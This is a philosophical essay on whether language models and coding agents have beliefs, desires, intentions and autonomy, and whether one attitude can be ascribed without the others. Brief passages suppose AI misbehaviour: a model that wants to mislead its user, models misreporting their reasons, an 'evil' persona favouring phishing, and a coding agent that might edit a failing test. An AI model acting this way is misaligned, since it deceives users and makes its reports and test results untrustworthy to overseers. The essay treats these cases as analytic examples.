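A model starts with the same numbers for both meanings of "bat", but its later layers change them according to the surrounding words. The word therefore ends up with different activations in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The relevant fact in Sita's case was that different inner states could lead to the same word. The model's activations may not be concepts, but the numbering of tokens doesn't show this.

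In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine a family of such arguments, which try to discredit mental descriptions of models by pointing to how the models work or how developers trained them. One of their targets is Emily Bender and her colleagues' 2021 claim that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

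Some people argue that mental states are superfluous because training already explains a model's output. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one without mental states is better. An account of a woman's neurons doesn't normally compete with the explanation that she took an umbrella because she expected rain. The explanation that a model predicts the next token is also compatible with any output, so it can't be used to predict which tasks the model will fail. Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. Models learned from text full of such reports, which plausibly explains why they produce them whether or not they have any experiences.

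Bender makes a different kind of argument, that a model's history rules out the mental state. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions by predicting what people write, or from later training on people's ratings. Nobody has shown that a model can't learn this. But a model that represents its users' intentions doesn't necessarily have intentions of its own, just as a detective who writes down a suspect's plans isn't planning a crime. So the reply shows that Bender's conclusion doesn't follow, but it gives little reason to think that models intend anything.

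They also question arguments from unreliable performance. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model that receives the word in three pieces never sees its letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Some of the inconsistent answers described in the previous section may have a similar explanation, though probably not those where a user has talked a model out of a familiar fact.

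### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer two further ways to answer the argument from missing intentions. One is to deny that words have meaning only if whatever produces them has an intention. A photocopier intends nothing, but its copy of a biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare because a person meant something by the original.

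New sentences can also inherit meaning. A simple program could replace each name in a sentence with another at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody had thought of it before. The name comes from earlier uses of "Plato", and the structure from the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale, because they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

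Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to patterns of words, so a model trained on a language with exactly the same sentences as English but very different meanings would turn out the same as one trained on English. That is true, but a photocopier would also work the same way on both languages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better point is that a photocopier preserves the original text while a model recombines it, so anyone who thinks meaning survives recombination has to explain how.

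Inheritance can't easily explain new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up a name for the person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. They think a better test is to have a model draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names. They expect models to manage this, and the parts wouldn't have existed until the model drew them.

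They consider whether somebody else's intentions could give the names their reference. The people who rate a model's answers can't be essential, because a model without such ratings could plausibly perform the task well enough. The developers' purposes can't be essential either, since one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user's intentions aren't needed, because a random process could generate the same request. Readers are the remaining candidate, but if a sound had linguistic meaning whenever someone could learn from it, a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet days would be speaking English.

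If the model has intentions, there is a simple explanation, which is that it intended to use the name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models' use of new names is some evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand these. Interpretationists judge an ascription of attitudes by how accurately and easily it predicts behaviour, and in how many situations. Suppose a model learns that Lu is a professor of French history, then says that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can predict this far more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by working through its calculations.

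Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, and that readers recognise Robespierre in the description and connect the name to him themselves. A better test would involve a name that the machine uses before anyone reads it. Suppose a coding agent writes "the Tuesday fault" in its notes as a label for a recurring error, and three hours later uses the label to find and fix the faulty code. A reader's pretence could not explain that success. A reductionist could still say that the label is only a marker that helps the program find a file, but would then have to say what more a name needs.

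### No pleasure and no needs

Another argument relies on the theory that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. If that theory is right and models can't feel pleasure, they have no desires and, on Stalnaker's definitions, no beliefs either. A related argument is that creatures tend to want what helps them survive and reproduce, whereas a language model has no biological needs, such as food.

Cappelen and Dever give three replies to the argument from pleasure:

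- Desire doesn't need pleasure. Josh wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race, though he takes no pleasure in seeming to have run it.
- Pleasure may matter only because it motivates people. If so, a state that motivates a system in some other way will do just as well.
- If desire really does require pleasure, the evidence that models have desires is also evidence that they feel pleasure.

Josh's case shows that someone can have a particular desire without a particular pleasure, but Josh can presumably enjoy other things, so the case doesn't show that something incapable of any pleasure could want anything. The second reply is better, at least for anyone who defines desire by what it leads people to do. The third is the weakest. It follows from their method, but a link between two attitudes supports attributing one only as strongly as the evidence supports attributing the other. The main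 evidence for desire in models is what they write and do, and as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, training plausibly explains why a model would write about feelings it didn't have.

Cappelen and Dever respond to the argument about need by pointing out that someone who never felt hunger would still be a person. They add that training, which keeps the settings that score well and changes those that score badly, can give a model aims, much as natural selection gave the heart the aim of circulating blood. But nobody thinks the heart *wants* to circulate blood. A history of selection may explain what something is for without giving it a desire, so this reply is not enough without the others.

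Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn use a longer argument of the same type. They argue that models have no interests, so nothing is good or bad for them. Nobody can therefore impose a real sanction on a model for saying something false, and anything that can't face sanctions can't make assertions. Cappelen and Dever answer that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, so retraining it on misinformation would be bad for it. They asked Claude what it wanted, and it listed goals such as understanding its users and correcting its mistakes. This list adds little, because models often misreport their reasons for choices, so the reply depends on the earlier case for desire.

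### Davidson and the typed answers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. In a 1990 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson simplified the test by giving the interrogator a single object and asking her to decide whether it thinks.

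Davidson observed that we can usually tell that a creature thinks without knowing what it thinks, for instance because we can see that it is a person. But in the Turing test the interrogator has only the object's typed words, so she can tell that it thinks only by finding out what it means by them. She can't find this out, because she never sees what connects the words with things in the world. A programmer might have supplied all the meaning and left the machine to shuffle words according to rules.

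So Davidson would bring the object into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things that she can see too. Even then she would need to know something about its past. A man might never have seen a dog but have often seen "cogs", which look exactly like dogs. If he sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word means cog. A computer that has never encountered a dog can't mean dog by "dog". Somebody's knowledge of dogs probably played a role in the computer's history, but Davidson thought this might not be enough to show that the computer itself knows anything about them.

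In a second essay from 1990, Davidson applied the holism of "Mental Events" to machines. He argued that to play chess one must want to win, or at least understand winning, which requires some idea of rules and games, so one desire requires many. A computer that reports that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 doesn't know this if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day. But Davidson allowed that a machine could have attitudes, and said it would be easy enough to add the missing information. A chess program falls short because it deals with only one subject. A modern language model can generate a great deal of text about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, so it doesn't fall short in breadth, though it may in other ways.

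Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, replied that lacking connections with the world rules out particular thoughts but not thinking altogether. A brain kept alive in a vat, with no history of contact with the world, couldn't think about Socrates, because nothing connects it with him. But it could dream, do mathematics and think that some four-legged creature is moving. It would understand what a leg is by knowing what legs do. Kuczynski argued that it would be absurd to call the brain stupid if it were physically just like Einstein's.

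This is persuasive about brains, but it is less clear that it helps the case for thinking machines. Most people already believe that a brain can think, so they assume that something is left when its connections are gone. Nobody can assume that about a machine when the question is whether it thinks. Kuczynski also took Davidson to be arguing that Turing's machine doesn't think, but Davidson mainly concluded that typed answers can't show whether it does, and he said explicitly that an artefact might think.

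Coding agents meet some of Davidson's demands that a chatbot in Turing's test can't. An engineer and her agent can both work on the same files and tests. She can move the fault from the date parser to another file and see whether the agent's reports and repairs follow it. If they do, that would be good evidence that the agent's word "parser" is connected with the parser. It would be much weaker evidence about what the agent means by "Turin", which refers to something outside the files and tests.

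### How much the links can carry

The seven links don't yet form a network, because their arrows point only one way. Leaving out the meanings of words and the final link to reasoning, they form two branches:

answers → knowledge → belief

answers → action → intention → goals

Showing that a machine lacks one of these attitudes rules out only the things that depend on that attitude. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't act and so doesn't answer questions. It might still have beliefs, though its answers could no longer serve as evidence of them. Likewise, if ChatGPT has no beliefs, it has no knowledge and gives no reliable answers, but nothing on the list rules out its having goals. The "all or none" conclusion therefore requires links between the branches. Searle's example of a presidential candidate links intention to belief, since nobody can intend to run for president without some beliefs.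 A link from belief to goals is harder to establish, because it needs an account of belief like Dennett's or Stalnaker's.

In their introduction, Cappelen and Dever describe something more like a circle. The case for beliefs is better if there are actions, the case for actions is better if there are reasons, the case for reasons is better if there are sayings, and the case for sayings is better if there are beliefs. But the same evidence can't count more than once, just as two witnesses who each rely on what the other told them are no better than one.

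Support also weakens along a chain. Take six steps: ChatGPT answers questions in the strong sense, its answers are actions, its actions come from intentions, its intentions give it goals, it can reason about how to reach them, and some further premise leads from there to self-government. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. The probability that all six hold is then:

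0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Goals, the fourth step, get about 0.66. Belief is only three steps along its branch, so it gets 0.73, or 0.81 if knowing something always includes believing it. The chain guarantees at least these figures. A conclusion could also be true for some other reason, and separate evidence, such as the experiments on planned rhymes, could raise its probability. Cappelen and Dever would probably put each step much higher than 0.9. At 0.99 the chain guarantees 0.94, so small disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the last. Long arguments in the other direction, like Butlin and Viebahn's, weaken in the same way.

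The sixth step needs another premise because the listed links don't include autonomy. The premise would have to be that whatever has goals and reasons about them directs itself by goals that are its *own*. Cappelen and Dever come closest to this when they suggest that models decide what to believe as much as people do. But Frankfurt's addicts can decide what to believe, pursue goals and reason about them without governing themselves.

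Different accounts of autonomy require the premise to add different things. Luck and colleagues would need it to supply motivations, Bratman would need lasting policies, and List would need hardly any addition. Operational autonomy requires neither the premise nor the rest of the chain.

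## Applying one concept to a machine while leaving the others open

An engineer who says that her coding agent thinks the fault is in the date parser mainly wants her colleagues to know where the agent will look next. Like most people who describe a machine in mental terms, she isn't trying to prove that it has a mind, and she would like to avoid taking a position on what it wants. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several ways to apply one mental concept to a machine while leaving the others open, and each has drawbacks.

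### What a thermostat wants

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to machines, even very simple ones, if people do so conservatively. He ascribed only three beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He ascribed to it no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that this description has little value for a single thermostat, which anyone can understand without it. But the same description fits thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, so people can use it without knowing how a particular thermostat works.

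McCarthy (1983) later proposed treating mental qualities "piecemeal" and asking when it is useful to ascribe each one. He thought that if people began by defining a mind, they would include most human qualities in the definition and conclude that no existing machine has a mind. They would then no longer use everyday psychology to help them understand machines.

McCarthy's thermostat has a goal as well as beliefs, so it is not an example of ascribing beliefs alone. gigasquid's blog summary of the 1979 paper, in *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), lists the three beliefs and the goal that the room should be OK. The beliefs depend on the goal, because "too cold" means colder than some standard and the goal supplies that standard. The goal also connects the beliefs with behaviour. In another draft from 1983, McCarthy ascribed beliefs and goals by a principle of rationality, on which a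 machine does what it thinks will achieve its goals. On this principle, a thermostat whose goal was to keep people cold could believe that the room was too cold for comfort and leave the heating off.

An atomist can try to remove the thermostat's goal by imagining that an electrician cuts its wire to the furnace. The thermostat still goes into one state below 18 degrees and another above 22, but it no longer controls anything and works only as a thermometer with three marks. Someone could say that it believes the room is below 18 degrees, a belief that implies no standard of comfort. But McCarthy ascribed beliefs to explain what machines do, and this thermostat no longer does anything. His approach lets people choose which beliefs to ascribe and leave out introspection, but it doesn't separate beliefs from goals.

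### Beliefs with a prefix

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the systems people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, and a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as wanting something. Interpretationists define real belief and desire in the same way. Chalmers only stipulates what the new words mean, so he takes no position on whether these systems really believe or want anything.

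With this vocabulary, an engineer can ask whether her agent quasi-believes that the server runs Linux, which affects the commands it will use, without arguing about whether programs can believe things. The prefix also avoids the common complaint, made by DeVita in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely, because a quasi-belief needn't be a mental state. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor.

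Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute to be much use. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its user, yet it seems to differ from a modern model in kind, not just in degree. Congdon adds that a user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain. The prefix can also hide gaps in behaviour. A person who believes that a file is missing will usually look for it, mention it and stop relying on it, but a model might do only two of these things, and the term "quasi-belief" does not indicate which. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough, and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is inconsistent.

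Researchers can test for such a core. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with results to predict. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then used a model's answers to some questions to predict its answers to others. For each case they used only one number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

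The predictions for highly capable models generally ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. So systems don't count as having quasi-beliefs so easily if they have to pass a test like this one, although Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

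To connect beliefs with decisions, they had to settle what the models were supposed to want, and in some of the questions they did this by instruction. Suppose the prompt says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, testing has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not testing has an expected cost of 2p. The model should order the test if

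1 − p < 2p

which means that p is more than one third. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Terra, changed its decisions close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often needed to be more confident before acting if the prompt presented the same choice as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that an aversion to risk could explain this, in which case the difference lies in something like desire and not in belief.

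Describing a model as having quasi-beliefs therefore leaves open whether it really believes anything, but we still have to interpret its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires together. Its decisions reveal what it quasi-believes about a patient only if it also has a quasi-desire to follow the instructions. The imaginary Weather Watcher that tracks the clouds without hoping for or wanting anything has no quasi-beliefs, because it does nothing that anyone could interpret.

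The prefix "quasi-" allows some mixed descriptions. A representationalist could say that an agent really believes the tests will fail and only quasi-wants them to pass. Anyone who accepts Stalnaker's definitions has to reject this description, because they define real belief in terms of real desire.

### Representing without believing

A more cautious speaker can avoid the word "belief" and say only that a model represents something. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, such as carrying information about the world and helping to cause behaviour, and argue that language models meet all five. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers could use probes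 to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. In another test, they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. The model still did equally well in those games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

Othello-GPT may be the nearest thing yet to a real Weather Watcher without hopes. It represents the board, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it prefers either side to win. But Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that it has beliefs without desires. They point out that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and that even representationalists such as Fodor generally don't separate beliefs entirely from desires. They distinguish representing the world from having attitudes at all, so the finding that a model represents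 the board leaves open whether it has beliefs or desires.

They are also undecided about coding agents. Such an agent divides a task into steps and changes its plan when a test fails, which looks like belief, desire and intention working together. But its goals come from a user, and it may start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes to a prompt can also make a model behave very differently.

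Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of unstable behaviour. Each session might be a separate agent with its own attitudes, so that the one playing chess has no interest in poetry. Or the model might have one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply defends the claim that the model has beliefs by attributing a desire to it, so it doesn't help someone who wants to leave open whether the model has desires.

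Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident that language agents have both beliefs and desires, because stored sentences about what an agent has observed and what it wants help to cause its behaviour. But on one theory they discuss, desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. If that is right and programs feel nothing, an agent with "the café is closed" in its memory file might believe this, on a representationalist view, and want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the pleasure theory, partly because they can conceive of someone who acts from duty without pleasure. A philosopher who accepts the theory can consistently say that the agent has beliefs but no desires. However, she has to assume from the start that belief doesn't require desire, so her conclusion about the agent is no evidence for atomism.

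An engineer could also distinguish two senses of "want". Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. Chris Heathwood distinguishes such dispositions from genuine attraction, and argues that only genuine attraction matters to how well someone's life goes. The engineer can therefore say that her agent wants the tests to pass, meaning only that it is disposed to make them pass, without implying that a failure would be bad for it. Grzankowski and colleagues recommend similar restraint. They think everyday practice gives some support for ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, if people understand these in undemanding terms, but they urge more caution about conscious experience.

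### Belief by degrees

Whether a machine believes something may not have a yes or no answer. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, and someone with half of those tendencies is an in-between case. Similarly, a woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so, refuse to wear them and feel revolted when she sees a pair. A system without conscious experience would never feel revolted, so on this view it could be an in-between believer at best.

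For practical purposes, Schwitzgebel suggests a new concept, belief*, that leaves out consciousness. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it gives that answer when asked, uses it in answers that depend on it, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. In 2025 he thought that models came close to this for familiar facts but fell short in general. For example, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt.

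This definition fits only a model that is trying to answer correctly, although a belief* seems to need no desire because the definition covers only what a model says and infers. A model that wanted to mislead its user might deny that Paris is the capital. Similarly, a woman who wanted to put off a suitor might wear the dungarees because she finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel allows for such cases in people by saying that the tendencies hold only if other things are equal.

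He also imagines a nursing robot. Someone moves the pills while it is away, and it returns to the drawer where it left them. People will naturally say that it thinks the pills are still there, but this explains its movements only because they assume it is fetching pills. A speaker who ascribes a belief* need not mention a desire, but usually assumes one.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung grades agency as a whole instead of a single attitude, using profiles with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help, and intentionality means acting for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on the other four dimensions.

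Dung holds that the other four dimensions all require some goal-directedness but are otherwise independent. He concedes that a robot that moved at random could, strictly speaking, work without help and affect its surroundings. He excludes it because he thinks real independence from outside control, a stronger idea than operational autonomy, arguably requires goals of one's own.

Dung's scheme includes belief only under intentionality. A bacterium has goals in his minimal sense, without needing beliefs, because it reliably avoids harmful substances and crediting it with that goal helps predict what it does. For belief, he adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's definition, which requires a believer's information to be sufficiently separate from its motives and able to combine with different ones. A system with no motives presumably couldn't meet this condition. On Dung's account, then, an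 engineer can say that her agent has a goal and leave open whether it has beliefs, but she can't say that it has beliefs and leave open whether it has a goal.

### Intention by definition

Some people need to judge a machine's intentions before philosophers have agreed on a theory of intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues formally define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

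Suppose an agent rewrites a parser, which makes the tests pass and also makes the log file longer. The agent intended to make the tests pass, because it could just as well have left the parser alone if they were certain to pass anyway. It didn't intend the longer log, because it would still have had the same reason to rewrite the parser if the log were certain to get longer anyway. The definition also correctly implies that a dental patient who expects her filling to hurt doesn't intend the pain, since guaranteeing the pain either way would not give her a reason to skip the filling.

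Ward and his colleagues show how to apply the definition of intention to language models by examining the models' behaviour. The definition requires a utility function, which stands in for the agent's desires, and a model of what causes what, which stands in for its beliefs. Someone who uses it can leave open whether the agent's attitudes are like a person's, but can't ascribe an intention without also ascribing these stand-ins for desire and belief.

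*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) assumes that current AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. This is a problem because liability often depends on someone's state of mind. In some American defamation cases, for instance, speakers are liable only if they knew a statement was false or were reckless about its truth. If a chatbot knows and intends nothing, a company might escape liability by using one.

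Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, which courts already apply to people in many areas of law. A court can treat an actor as if it intended the consequences, or ask whether the people who built or used the program took reasonable care to reduce the risk. A standard of reasonable care would work equally well if programs turned out to have intentions. It is a sensible way to allocate responsibility, but it doesn't help an engineer predict what her agent will do.

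### Who has the attitudes?

A belief and a desire together explain an action only if the same thing has both. With a language model, it isn't obvious what that thing is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The trained network, which is the same in every conversation | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
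| **Hardware** | The chips that run the model | One chip can serve many conversations, and one conversation can move between data centres |
| **Virtual instance** | One model taking part in one conversation | A user can make it behave as if it had suddenly acquired a new character |
| **Thread** | One conversation, even if the company switches models partway through | The new model has to rebuild its internal states from the transcript |
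| **Persona** | A stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant | Many of the characters that models play may be too unstable to count |

Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate, and that two views combining personas with instances or models are also promising. Their example is Claude's line about the rabbit. If a company switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the activations that favoured "rabbit", and might finish with "habit" instead. The old model's plan, if it was one, would be lost without anyone having reconsidered it. By contrast, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the mind in a character that emerges in the conversation and that the user and one or more models sustain together.

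A model's beliefs and desires may both change with its persona, so combining one persona's beliefs with another's desires could describe neither persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, activation along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" persona, the activation was strong for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for truth similarly depended on the persona.

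Attitudes can also vary between copies of the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but answers given after the same piece were generally better predictors.

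These differences could mislead someone looking for belief without desire. Suppose a researcher finds that a model has the same factual information in every conversation but no steady preferences. She might conclude that the model has beliefs but no desires. But if the information guides action only within conversations, each with its own aims, then the believers are the separate instances, which also have desires, and the model is more like a reference book they all consult.

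### Four claims about a coding agent

Suppose an engineer, reporting on one overnight session, writes that the agent believes a test will fail, wants it to pass, intends to rewrite the date parser and is autonomous. The table lists the assumptions behind each claim, with a separate row for each sense of "autonomous".

| Claim | What it assumes about the other concepts | What may stay undecided |
|---|---|---|
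| **It believes the test will fail** | Desires, if having beliefs means being predictable by ascribing beliefs and desires | Whether it wants anything, if beliefs are inner representations that need not guide action; whether it intends anything or governs itself |
| **It wants the test to pass** | Some beliefs about tests, if it wants this *as* the passing of a test; also beliefs about means, if wanting is a disposition to do what one believes will work | Whether it has settled on a plan; whether it endorses the desire |
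| **It intends to rewrite the parser** | Beliefs about the parser, and an aim that rewriting it would serve | Whether it finds anything pleasant; whether it governs itself |
| **It is autonomous** (it works unsupervised) | Nothing | Whether it believes, wants or intends anything |
| **It is autonomous** (it governs itself) | Beliefs, and desires or values of its own; on Bratman's account, also plans and policies | Whether it has plans for the future, on accounts such as Frankfurt's |

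She can weaken the first claim by writing that the agent's notes list the test as likely to fail. That is true whether or not the agent believes anything, but her colleagues will learn less about what to expect from the agent. An agent that predicts a failure might repair the parser, edit the test or leave a message for the engineer, depending on what it is trying to do. To help her colleagues predict which, she has to say something about the agent's goals, at least in the minimal sense in which a bacterium has goals.

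The claim about intention commits her to the most about this task, but she can check part of it. She could make the test pass by some other means and see whether the agent stops rewriting the parser. If it stops, that is some evidence that it was rewriting the parser to make the test pass. If it carries on, it may have had another aim, such as tidy code, or it may be following its list of steps regardless of their purpose. To help tell these apart, she could block its access to the parser and see whether it looks for another way to fix the dates.

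She also has to attribute the belief and the preference to the same subject. If the belief about the test belongs to this session and the preference for tidy code shows up only as a tendency across thousands of sessions, she needs evidence that the preference was active that night before using the two together to explain what the agent did.

If by "autonomous" she means only that the agent ran for eight hours and nobody checked on it, she can write exactly that.
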